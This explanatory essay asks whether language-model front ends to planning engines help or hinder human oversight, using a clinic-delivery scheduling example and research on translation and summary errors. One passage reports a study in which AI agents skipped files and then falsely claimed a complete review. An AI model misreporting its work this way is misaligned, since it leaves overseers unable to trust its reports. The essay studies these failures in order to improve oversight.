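# Do natural-language front ends to automated planning tools weaken or strengthen human oversight?

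## Planning engines, language front ends and the meaning of oversight

A planning engine is software that searches for a sequence of actions, a schedule or an allocation that meets stated goals under stated constraints. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) mentions staff rosters, food production and construction projects among the things people schedule this way. Often a person still has to approve the engine's plan, and that person tends to know the business much better than they know the software. Since about 2023, developers have been adding language front ends, which are language models that turn a user's words into input for the engine and turn the engine's output back into prose. People disagree about whether these front ends will make approvers better or worse at catching a bad plan.

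### What goes in and what comes out

A planning engine can work only from a formal model, which is a machine-readable statement of the actions, goals, constraints and priorities. Researchers often write this model in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains PDDL with the example of a truck. One file lists the kinds of object and the available actions, such as driving a truck between connected cities. Another file describes the particular case, in which the truck is in Paris with a package and the package should end up in London. The engine returns a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

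Other engines take equations. Suppose a truck has an eight-hour shift and four clinics are waiting for a delivery.

| Clinic | Hours needed | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 6 |

Serving all four would take twelve hours, so at least one clinic has to wait. The length of the shift is a hard constraint, a condition every plan must meet. The priorities are soft preferences: a plan earns credit for each clinic it serves, but it remains a valid plan if it leaves one out. Let *a* equal 1 if the truck serves clinic A and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the others. The formal model is then:

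maximise 5*a* + 4*b* + 3*c* + 6*d*

subject to 3*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + 4*d* ≤ 8, with each of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* equal to 0 or 1.

Of the sixteen possible selections from four clinics, twelve fit into the shift. The engine picks A, B and C, which fill the eight hours and have a combined priority of 12. The next-best selection is A and D, which takes seven hours and has a combined priority of 11. The engine's actual output is closer to "*a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 1, *d* = 0, objective 12".

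A dispatcher could check that by hand, but real models are much harder to check. In the project-scheduling formulation that Lera-Leri and colleagues use, each activity has a zero-or-one variable for every time at which it might finish. A hundred activities and two hundred time slots can produce up to 20,000 variables, and the schedule is the list of variables set to 1. Corrêa and colleagues tested engines on problems whose plans run to more than a thousand steps.

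The notation is a barrier even when the problem is small. In PlanPilot, a tool for exploring the possible plans for a task, the command `+~occurs(action((stack,a,b)),4)`, for example, rules out stacking block a on block b at step 4 (Horn and Gnad, *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*). In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) translate a parent's wish never to bring the kids shopping into the formula □¬at(kid, store), and they consider this language unsuitable for a lay person to write.

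*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine that Microsoft's cloud business uses to assign servers to data centres, down to the supplier, the delivery date and the row of floor tiles where the hardware will stand. The company's planners confirm that the result meets business needs. They know the commercial context but are not necessarily experts in optimisation. To find out why the engine had made a choice, they often had to ask the engineers who built it, sometimes over several rounds, and a satisfactory answer could take days.

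### What the front end does

The front end translates the user's request into the formal model, reports the computed plan in prose, and answers questions about it. Suppose, for example, that a planner asks what it would cost to supply one retailer only from factory F. In the design that Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe, the language model adds a constraint to the formal model that blocks shipments to that retailer from every other factory. The engine solves the altered problem, and the language model explains how the new plan differs from the old one. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) had already described this process, with the change written as code, in OptiGuide, which Microsoft used for server deployment.

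The language model works at both ends of that loop but not in the middle. In PlanCopilot, Horn and Gnad's chat front end to PlanPilot, the language model is "deliberately not asked to plan, count, or reason about solutions". Fouilhé and colleagues divide the language work among separate translators for goals, questions and explanations, and leave the planning to specialised algorithms. Lera-Leri and colleagues apply the same separation to explaining a plan. A solver finds the smallest set of constraints that prevents the user's preferred alternative, and a language model then writes the explanation. This arrangement is common but not universal. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes the separation of language from optimisation as an established feature of existing systems, but also lists guiding the search itself among the current roles of language models.

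Conversational planning is older than language models of this kind. In the 1990s, University of Rochester researchers built a series of systems that people could talk to about routing and scheduling freight trains (*The TRAINS Project*). Allen, Miller and colleagues reported in *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* that all their test subjects could solve route-planning problems with the 1995 version after minimal training, even though the speech recogniser had a word error rate of 30%. *TRIPS* (Ferguson and Allen, 1999) describes the successor, which helped a manager plan the evacuation of an island before a hurricane and used a separate planner, router and scheduler for the computation. Ferguson and Allen thought users could not in practice specify all their goals in advance in any reasonably complex setting. People would discover new constraints and add objectives as they went.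 Fouilhé and colleagues describe planning today in much the same way, as a process in which the human guides the engine and keeps revising what to ask for.

Poor performance is no longer much of a reason to keep language models out of the search, though it was the usual one and Horn and Gnad still give it. Corrêa and colleagues gave several models 360 newly generated planning tasks and checked every answer with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner in the comparison, while GPT-3.5, a few years older, had solved none.

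There are better arguments for conventional planners. A conventional planner guarantees that any plan it returns is valid and that it will find a plan if one exists, though a time limit may cut the search short. A language model guarantees neither, and it uses vastly more computing power and energy. The 245 tasks also required only some valid plan, which in the clinic problem would mean accepting any of the twelve selections that fit into the shift. Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

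The division of labour also appeals to someone who has to approve the plan, because the figures in the summary come from a computation that somebody can run again. But the guarantees cover only the search. If the front end has misstated the problem, the engine will solve the wrong one, and *VeriSimpl* (2026) warns that a faulty formal model can look very similar to a correct one. The guarantees also don't cover the language model's summary of the result. Horn and Gnad found a case in their logs where the language model reported a figure inconsistent with the tool's output.

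### Oversight as an ability

Human oversight here means a person's actual ability to understand a proposed decision, notice when it is wrong, and change or refuse it. Many organisations would call a plan overseen if a named person signed it off, but that standard is too weak to be useful for this question.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) breaks that ability into four conditions. The overseer needs causal power, which for a dispatcher means being able to send the truck somewhere else. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see that something is going wrong and what would help. They need self-control, the capacity to decide on an action and carry it through, which fatigue or boredom can destroy. They also need fitting intentions, meaning they must want to prevent the harm. A language front end mainly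 affects epistemic access. It cannot give a dispatcher authority that the employer has withheld, and better explanations will do little for someone who has to approve forty plans in a morning.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for evidence of trouble against a background of normal operation. The evidence has to be available, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A chat window could make evidence more available without helping the person notice or interpret it. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of human control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

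If oversight is an ability, it can be tested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of doing so. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been trained and warned against trusting the system too much, and that there is a stop button. Or researchers can have overseers monitor a system for a set period and record whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it even if its overseers never catch an error. The experiment measures the ability itself, but it takes money and expertise, and its result may not carry over to another workplace.

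For a planning tool, such an experiment would mix some bad plans in with good ones and count how many of each the approvers accept and reject. Both counts matter, because a dispatcher who rejected everything would catch every bad plan but also block every good one. Over-reliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Sterz and colleagues find both in the literature. Some people miss an automated system's errors, and others override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much.

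Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. It is the tendency to favour an automated aid's output and to discount evidence against it, or not to look for any. It can lead to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, as when a dispatcher sends a truck to clinic C because the plan includes it, despite having a message that the clinic is closed today. An omission error is missing a problem because the software raised no alarm, as when the dispatcher does not notice that a van's refrigeration has failed.

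### The two claims

The case for language front ends begins with making plans accessible to the people who approve them. An approver who cannot read a plan and must wait days for an explanation will question very little. Lera-Leri and colleagues call answering users' questions about a recommendation "crucial to ensure human oversight" of the decisions that follow. Simchi-Levi and colleagues discuss democratising supply chain technology and report that language models have cut the time to a decision from days and weeks to minutes and hours.

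An experiment supports part of this. Horn and Gnad gave ten volunteers, only one of whom had heard of automated planning, a five-minute introduction and twelve tasks in a world of stackable blocks. Each volunteer did the tasks once with PlanPilot's own commands and once with the chat front end, and half started with each. They solved all twelve tasks in 16 minutes with the front end, and an average of 9.5 in 45 minutes with the commands. The sample was small and the blocks world is simple, but all ten volunteers were faster with the front end, whichever tool they used first. A larger limitation is that the tasks only asked people to get information out of the tool, such as which decision most narrows the remaining options. Nobody had to decide whether to approve a plan or spot a bad one. The study shows that a chat front end helps novices get information about plans, but it did not test what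 they do with that information.

Critics of these front ends worry that a fluent summary ends up replacing the judgement it was meant to inform. Someone who reads three clear sentences about a schedule feels they have reviewed the schedule, and may go no further. If the language model has left out a serious drawback or got a number wrong, the sentences will read just as smoothly, so the approver has no particular reason to open the underlying plan and may sign off having checked only the summary. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), does not discuss chat but makes the general point that when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Gaube and colleagues, reviewing the research, conclude that explanations do not guarantee meaningful understanding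 or reliable intervention.

Natural-language front ends can also remove a check on planning, a loss that talk of democratisation tends to hide. Simchi-Levi and colleagues count it as a gain that planners can now use the tools without a human in the loop, meaning the engineer or data scientist who used to answer their questions. That person was slow and expensive, but an engineer who knew the model might also have noticed that the planner was asking the wrong question or that the model was out of date.

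Much of the disagreement is about whether people who get a quick, readable answer use it to examine the plan more closely or take it as permission to stop examining it. Neither side can settle this by argument.

A fair test should also compare a chat front end with the same approver, given the same time and authority, working from the engine's raw output and relying on an engineer who might take days to reply. Few workplaces ever had an ideal approver who read the whole plan and thought it over. People deferred to automated recommendations long before those came in fluent prose. The EDPS cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers were formally responsible for deciding between custody and rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the algorithm, even though it only put people into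 three categories and neither planned nor chatted. Planners could also ignore an engine they did not understand and go back to their own spreadsheets, and wasting a good plan this way is a failure just as rubber-stamping a bad one is.

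## Turning a spoken request into a formal problem

Suppose the dispatcher with four clinics and an eight-hour shift adds one sentence to the request: "D should not wait until tomorrow if we can help it." The language front end has to turn that sentence into a line of the formal model, and that line determines which clinics get a delivery today.

### From a sentence to a formula

*An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework* (Favier, La and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that turns a request into a formal problem in stages. The user types a constraint in everyday language, and a language model breaks it into smaller, more explicit conditions. The dispatcher's sentence might become "the truck serves clinic D" and "it does so before the shift ends". The model also briefly explains its choices. If the conditions don't match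 what the user meant, the user can correct them at this point, still in everyday language.

The language model then encodes each condition in PDDL3, a version of the planning language that can also express conditions on the whole course of a plan, such as something that must never happen. A program checks the syntax, and a different language model translates the formula back into prose for the user. The engine looks for a plan, and a visualisation tool animates it. A user who dislikes the result can add, delete or switch off constraints and repeat the process.

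The encoding depends on the engine. For a conventional planner, the condition on clinic D could be a goal in the problem file, `(served D)`. In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, it could be ◇served(D), meaning that at some point the truck has served D. The □ in the formula about never bringing the kids shopping means "at every point". In the mathematical program for the clinics, the condition is the equation *d* = 1.

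Most systems then run automatic checks. A parser tests whether the text obeys the grammar of the formal language, the engine tries to find a plan, and a validator can confirm that the plan reaches the goal stated in the formal model. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists errors that such checks reliably expose, including undeclared objects and missing facts about the starting state. Developers often feed the error messages back to the language model so it can try again. But none of these checks compares the formal model with what the dispatcher said.

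### One request, two plans

If the front end treats the sentence about clinic D as a soft preference, the plan may not change, since the engine already picks A, B and C even though D has the highest priority of the four. If the front end treats the sentence as a hard constraint, it adds *d* = 1. The best selection is then the earlier runner-up, A and D, which scores one priority point lower and leaves B and C waiting until tomorrow.

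There is more than one way to write a soft preference, too. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, describe two common ones. A weighted penalty subtracts points when a plan violates the preference, so the engine can trade it against everything else. For the clinics, the engine would maximise

5*a* + 4*b* + 3*c* + 6*d* − *w*(1 − *d*),

where *w* is the penalty for leaving D out. A lexicographic model ranks the preferences instead, and no gain on a lower-ranked one can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one.

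| Reading of the sentence | Change to the formal model | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, and D's priority of 6 already covers it | None | A, B, C |
| Soft, with a penalty below 1 | Subtract *w*(1 − *d*) | A, B, C |
| Soft, with a penalty above 1 | Subtract *w*(1 − *d*) | A, D |
| Soft, but ranked above everything else | Serve D if any plan can, then maximise the rest | A, D |
| Hard | Add *d* = 1 | A, D |

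The dispatcher never mentioned a penalty. If the front end sets one, it determines how much clinic D matters compared with B and C, and a person is supposed to oversee that kind of decision.

The last two rows give the same plan today, but they are different models. On a day with a three-hour shift, the truck could not serve D, so the hard version would have no solution, while the ranked version would send the truck to A. Someone who checked only today's plan could not tell which model the front end had written.

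Favier and colleagues make every constraint hard so that users can explore specific alternatives quickly, and they accept that an added constraint can make the problem unsolvable. Their pipeline would lose the qualifier "if we can help it". Fouilhé and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who lists all the goals and separately selects the ones that the next plan must meet. That seems to me the safer default for oversight, though it requires more work from the user.

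Goel and colleagues tested how well language models recover these distinctions from text, using 355 problems that include travel bookings and nurse rosters. In their method, the language model fills in a fixed structure with separate places for hard constraints, soft constraints and priorities, and ordinary code turns that structure into input for the engine. This method got 88.5% right, compared with 83.7% when the language model wrote the engine's code directly.

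Both methods did much better when the text labelled each condition "required" or "preferred". They scored 98.8% on those problems, compared with 85.0% and 76.1% on problems that showed priority only through wording such as "must" or "want". The second group also involved assembling whole trips rather than just choosing from a list, so the wording may not explain the entire drop.

Some of the mistakes closely resemble the clinic case. On 75 problems with more elaborate rankings, the structured method made six errors. In five, it gave up preferences to save money because the language model had combined preferences and cost in one weighted sum. In the sixth, it gave the highest priority to the preferences that, according to the request, should have been given up first.

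### How often the translation is right

In one test, most of GPT-4o's translations passed the automatic checks but described the wrong task. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, gave language models descriptions of simple tasks, such as restacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, and asked them to write each one as a PDDL problem file. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right task.

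Measuring that last figure took some work because people can write the same task in many ways. The Planetarium software turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds any goal facts that the file leaves implicit, and checks whether renaming the objects can make the graph match that of a reference file. Some failures were fairly clerical. The language models kept declaring object types that the domain file did not use, and accuracy rose a good deal when Zuo and colleagues did not count this as an error.

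Current models get nearly all of these tasks right. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on about 60 Planetarium problems per run, with up to two rounds of repair. All the final files were solvable, and between 93% and 100% had the same meaning as the reference.

People's requests are often less tidy than those descriptions. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 informal goals from employees of their company, more than half of them written by people who had never used PDDL. Half of the goals were impossible to express in the formal model provided, and the right response was to say so. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, with one syntax error between them. But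 in 18 of the 270 responses to impossible goals, a model wrote a formal goal anyway. A dispatcher who asked for "the friendliest driver" might get a plan back and reasonably assume that it took friendliness into account.

Problems with durations, quantities and something to minimise are harder to assess. Rosa and colleagues tried 60 of these per run, and their automatic checks accepted 93% to 100% of the files from the two newer models. Only 7% to 25% matched the reference file exactly. Exact matching is a very strict test. On one set of Planetarium problems, Opus 4.7 got the meaning right every time but matched the reference exactly only 77% of the time. No test of meaning was available for the harder problems, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches matter. Some of the errors they describe certainly could, such as leaving out the quantity to minimise. Given such a file, an engine can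 still return a valid plan that isn't the one the user wanted.

Only one of the checks in that study looked at meaning, so its reliability matters. It used a language model as a critic to compare each file with the original text. Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 of the critic's verdicts from their main experiments, which used the small model GPT-4.1-mini. The critic agreed with the human judgement in 13 of them, which is close to chance, and accepted three of the seven files that misrepresented the task. A stronger model may well do better.

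Mathematical programs have the same problem. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, gave 561 optimisation tasks to 11 language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 91.3% and GPT-5.5 solved 79.7%. Of the 6,171 programs the models wrote, 4,602 ended with the engine reporting the status "OPTIMAL", but 338 of those, about one in fourteen, had the wrong value. "OPTIMAL" means that no better solution exists for the formal model the engine received. In these cases the engine had correctly solved a formal model that didn't match the task, as can happen when the front end leaves out a constraint.

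The other 1,569 programs never reached that status, so most of the failures in this test were visible, but that will not hold everywhere. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, attributes only 21% to 31% of failures to coding errors, which error messages can help to fix. It also cites a test on problems built from several parts, in which the engine could solve 91.1% of the models DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, but only 0.5% of the models were correct.

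A formal model can misstate the problem and still produce the right answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, had experts inspect 6,292 formulations from 13 language models. Among those that produced the correct optimal value, between 1% and 31% misstated the problem, depending on the language model. For example, a formulation might turn "exactly two" into "at most two", which changes the answer only when choosing fewer than two gives a better result. The study's catalogue of errors includes turning hard constraints into preferences and preferences into hard constraints. The study left out the strongest commercial models because they made too few errors on these fairly easy problems.

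### Stating constraints in one's own words

These benchmarks leave out the user, who may notice a bad translation and fix it. Ye, Luebbers and Gombolay tested this with 30 people in *A Natural Language Interface for Multi-Constraint Spatiotemporal Planning*, a study for the 2026 robotics conference ICRA. Participants planned routes for a simulated ship in the Gulf of Mexico. Each used three methods in random order: clicking on the map to steer, choosing constraints from menus, and typing requests that GPT-4 translated into code for a scheduler and a route planner.

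The tasks ranged from visiting certain places in any order to visiting the furthest coral reef while staying close to the coast. To avoid suggesting wording to participants, the researchers showed them a video of the intended route and asked them to reproduce the route, with up to five attempts per map.

| | Manual control | Menu templates | Language interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time, compared with templates | 49% less | – | 27% less |
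| Travel time, as a multiple of the target route's | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Average attempts before accepting a plan | 2.67 | 3.13 | 1.90 |
| Usability score (higher is better) | 73.5 | 69.4 | 84.0 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 30.1 | 26.4 | 15.8 |
| Invalid plans, out of 150 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The language interface was easier to use than the menus and produced equally good routes in less time. Part of its advantage came from the choice of tasks, since the menus had no direct way to express two of the five task types. That advantage is fair to count, because real users will also want things the menus don't offer.

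The last row is the most interesting for oversight. GPT-4 misread about 5% of the attempts, often by taking a request to visit A, B and C as a request to visit any one of them. Yet people ended up with about as many invalid plans whichever method they used, which suggests that they caught most of the misreadings. They were very well placed to do so, because they had just watched a video of the correct route and a ship that skipped two of its three stops would have been obvious on the map. An approver usually has no video of the right answer, and many misread constraints would be harder to see in a plan.

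### Who still sees the formal model

Li, Guo and colleagues describe a traditional process in which a stakeholder explains the task, specialists interpret it, optimisation experts write the mathematical model, and technical staff turn it into code. Several people therefore have to understand the request well enough to write it down precisely, and any of them might ask the dispatcher what "if we can help it" means.

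A language front end lets the dispatcher skip all of them. Favier and colleagues make it a design principle that users never deal with the PDDL directly. They have in mind people such as first responders, who need a workable plan within minutes. Their paper demonstrates the system but does not measure how often users notice a wrong translation. Fouilhé and colleagues ran a user study, but they switched off the component that translates new goals so that all participants would solve the same task. Some participants in the ship study preferred the menus because they could see every parameter that went into the plan.

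A natural-language front end lets more people state constraints, but fewer people see the resulting formal model. I think the harm depends largely on how much of the model the front end writes. In the video-game testing that Balyo and colleagues have in mind, an expert writes the rules of the game once, software reads the starting state from the game itself, and the language model supplies only the goal, so a mistake in translating the request can be in only a few lines. If the front end writes the whole model from a conversation, a mistake could be anywhere in it, and perhaps nobody involved has read it.

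Asking the user to clarify ambiguous requests also helps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that one tool for translating requests into temporal logic was right 86% of the time when users helped to resolve ambiguities and 44% of the time when they did not. The dispatcher could settle the clinic request in seconds if the front end asked whether D should go ahead even when B and C would then have to wait.

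Without that question, a requirement mistaken for a preference is much easier to catch than a preference mistaken for a requirement. If the dispatcher meant that D must go today and the plan lists A, B and C, the missing clinic is the one they just asked about. If they meant only a mild preference and the plan lists A and D, they see the clinic they asked for and have little reason to look further, and the plan doesn't show that the truck could have served three clinics instead of two.

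## From computed plan to written summary: what gets left out

The front end has translated the clinic request, the engine has picked A, B and C, and the dispatcher reads one line in the chat window: "This plan serves three of four clinics at the highest total priority." The line is true, but a dispatcher who relies on it to approve the plan won't know that the most urgent clinic gets nothing today, that the truck has no time to spare, or that another plan, scoring only one point lower, would still work with a 30-minute delay.

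### What the engine can return

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, a study for the 2026 planning conference ICAPS, Krarup, Coles and colleagues give each action in a plan a start time and a duration. A metric scores the plan, for example by its total time or by a sum of things like energy use and risk.

An engine can also return facts about how good the plan is and how easily it could fail. Slack is unused time or resources that let the plan absorb a delay. A binding constraint is a limit the plan uses up completely, so loosening it may allow a better plan. A bound is a score that no plan can beat. A short summary tends to leave these out and keep the main actions, the total and a word like "best".

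| What the engine can return | For the clinics | What the dispatcher's one line keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Serve A, B and C | The number of clinics, but not which ones |
| Score | 12 | "Highest", without the figure |
| Proof of optimality | No selection scores more than 12 | "Highest" |
| Slack | None | Nothing |
| Binding constraint | The eight-hour shift; with a ninth hour the truck could serve A, C and D and score 14 | Nothing |
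| Near-best alternative | A and D, which scores 11 and leaves an hour unused | Nothing |

The proof uses an upper bound. If the truck could serve part of a clinic, its best choice would be A, D and half of C, for 12.5 points. No selection of whole clinics can beat that, and the priorities are whole numbers, so such a selection can score at most 12. An engine that ran out of time might have found only the bound of 12.5 and a plan to serve A and D, which scores 11. The dispatcher would then know that no other plan could beat this one by more than 1.5 points.

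The last two rows of the table require extra runs of the engine. It has to solve the problem again with the first selection ruled out to find the runner-up, and solve a version with a longer shift to value a ninth hour. If nobody requests those runs, the front end can't report either result.

A summary can be faulty in four ways. It can leave out a decisive fact, as the dispatcher's line does. It can include a false one, such as "the truck can't serve D today", when A and D together fit into seven hours. It can sound more certain than the output warrants, for instance if the engine ran out of time when A and D was the best plan it had found so far, and the front end called that "the best plan". And it can present the best plan in the formal model as the best plan in practice. Whether "Serving A, B and C is the best use of the truck today" is true depends on whether the hours and priorities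 in the model are right, which the engine can't establish.

### Omissions

Most measurements of these faults come from medicine and science rather than planning. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians gave feedback on 147 patient-chart summaries and mostly liked them. According to *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), the physicians also flagged 46 omissions but only five hallucinations, meaning statements that the record did not support. The gap was smaller in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), where 47% of GPT-4's summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations, though some of the hallucinations occurred because the model filled in text that researchers had redacted.

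Those counts include only the omissions that reviewers noticed. Lin and colleagues searched for omissions more systematically. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would carry over into a summary. For 25 other admissions, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the summary and then listed sentences that looked important but that the summary had not covered. Two clinicians each reviewed the top ten candidates per admission. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with about 0.3 per summary in the physicians' feedback. The tools and standards differed, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap suggests that people miss most omissions unless something points them out.

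Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves nothing in the text to inspect. Readers who doubt a figure can look it up, but they will notice a missing one only if they know that it exists and matters.

### Deciding which facts matter

Every summary leaves things out, including the explanations of plans that people give each other. Krarup and colleagues studied what people keep. They gave 20 participants four planning problems, each with its best plan. They then added a constraint that made the plan worse or the problem unsolvable, and asked participants to explain why. In one problem, about delivering meat and cereals, participants had to explain why the job took longer in an unrefrigerated truck.

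The researchers compared the 160 explanations with abstractions of each problem. An abstraction is a version of the problem with some detail removed, such as a truck that no longer uses fuel or meat that no longer spoils. If removing a detail makes the two plans equally good, that detail is a cause of the difference between them. Krarup and colleagues measure this as

convergence = 1 − (difference with the detail removed) / (original difference).

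A value of 1 means that the detail accounts for the whole difference, and a value of 0 means that it is irrelevant.

The same test works for the clinics. Insisting on D loses one priority point. With a nine-hour shift, the engine picks A, C and D whether or not the dispatcher insists on D, so that one-point difference disappears and convergence is 1. A front end could therefore write, "D is left out because the shift is an hour too short to serve A, C and D." That sentence is about as short as the original, and it shows the dispatcher a possible fix, such as approving an hour of overtime.

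Participants' explanations were often of this kind. Of the 160 explanations, 151 cited at least one detail that the researchers could remove from the problem, and 123 gave a cause rather than just describing how the plans differed. But participants also gave wrong causes. Of the 265 details they cited, 60% accounted for the whole difference between the plans, 22% for part of it and 18% for none of it. In a problem about a satellite, several participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second camera, although the satellite could do both while doing something else.

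A front end connected to an engine could test a cause like that before it wrote the sentence. When Lera-Leri and colleagues asked a language model directly why a schedule ruled out an alternative, it often referred vaguely to constraints without identifying which ones mattered. When they supplied the reasons the solver had found, the explanations included more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors. Neither study tested whether better explanations help readers catch more bad plans.

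### False statements

False statements that involve numbers are easier to catch than omissions, because a program can compare each figure with the engine's output. Horn and Gnad found one such error, an inconsistent figure, in their logs. Changes of wording are harder to catch and can matter just as much. In the chart-review study, one summary described a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve as "severe". In two of the emergency-department summaries, GPT-4 reported the interim plan as the final one. A planning front end that has tried several versions of a schedule could easily make the same mistake.

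"Infeasible" is a particularly risky word. In the method that Lera-Leri and colleagues use, the solver looks for a plan that includes what the user asked for and is no worse than the existing plan. If it finds none, it reports the problem as infeasible, which means only that the user's alternative would make the plan worse. For the clinics, no selection that includes D scores 12, so the solver would report infeasibility, and a poorly designed front end might tell the dispatcher that serving D is impossible. Lera-Leri and colleagues warn that language models can wrongly call an alternative infeasible when asked to explain a result directly.

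A front end can also misreport its own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents on tasks that required them to read a set of files. The agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. A planning front end would do the equivalent if it said "I compared the alternatives" after running the engine only once. That claim is hard to catch from the plan alone, but a log of the engine's runs would show that it was false.

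### Certainty

Language models often change how certain a statement sounds even when they keep its content. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one example, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as a possible cause of a finding on a scan, and the model reworded this to say that the disease was the cause.

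Another language model judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Its judgements matched the consensus of human raters better than the average individual rater's did. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of the rewrites changed the certainty, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. The highest rates came from rewriting findings as newspaper copy, where confident claims are common. Human-written news coverage of the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the models, but the human writers were not given the same instructions.

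Rates were lower for whole documents, which are closer to what a planning front end summarises. They were 15% to 25% of claims for academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of sentences for radiology reports. Belem and colleagues treat these figures as initial evidence because they had not fully validated the method for longer texts. Larger models were not consistently better. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse for the radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This increase is a concern for any organisation where one assistant summarises a plan, another puts the summary in an email and a third condenses the email for a meeting.

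Explicitly asking the models to preserve certainty, along with two related instructions, made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common but didn't reduce the total number of changes much. Around 40% of the scientific rewrites still changed the level of certainty. A planning front end would be safer if ordinary code copied the engine's status, such as "best plan found within the time limit", into the summary without paraphrasing it.

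### Best in the model, best in the world

The remaining fault occurs when the reader loses sight of the conditions under which "optimal" holds. Copying the engine's status would not prevent this, because "optimal" accurately describes the engine's result.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured a very similar fault. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts and looked for three changes: dropping the group or quantity to which a result applied, turning the past tense into the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that two weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people who were already receiving either certain treatments or none. Llama 3.3 described the drug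 as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease.

The three models with the worst results, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the language models' summaries as in experts' summaries for a medical journal's digest. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation in summaries of abstracts. Summaries from three Claude models, however, did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

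The same changes can happen when a plan is summarized. The engine's result is roughly "given these hours and priorities, A, B and C scored highest". Dropping the condition, switching to the present tense and phrasing the result as advice turns it into "you should serve A, B and C".

The clinic summary leaves out the condition that every job takes exactly as long as the model assumes. If the truck loses 30 minutes, it can finish only two of the three clinics, scoring 9 if it misses C and less if it misses A or B. The runner-up, A and D, scores 11 even with a delay of up to an hour. If such delays happen on a fraction *q* of days and C always comes last, the engine's plan averages 12 − 3*q*, so the runner-up is better when delays happen on more than one day in three. The dispatcher probably has a good idea of how often the truck runs late, but the one-line summary gives them no reason to think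 about it.

### Whether the front end checks the engine

A front end could in principle check the engine's output and warn the approver when it looks wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested something similar in software security. They gave language models functions written in C or C++, together with notes from a code-analysis program, and asked whether each function had a security flaw. The notes listed the safety checks that the program had found and those that seemed to be missing. The models could verify every note against the code.

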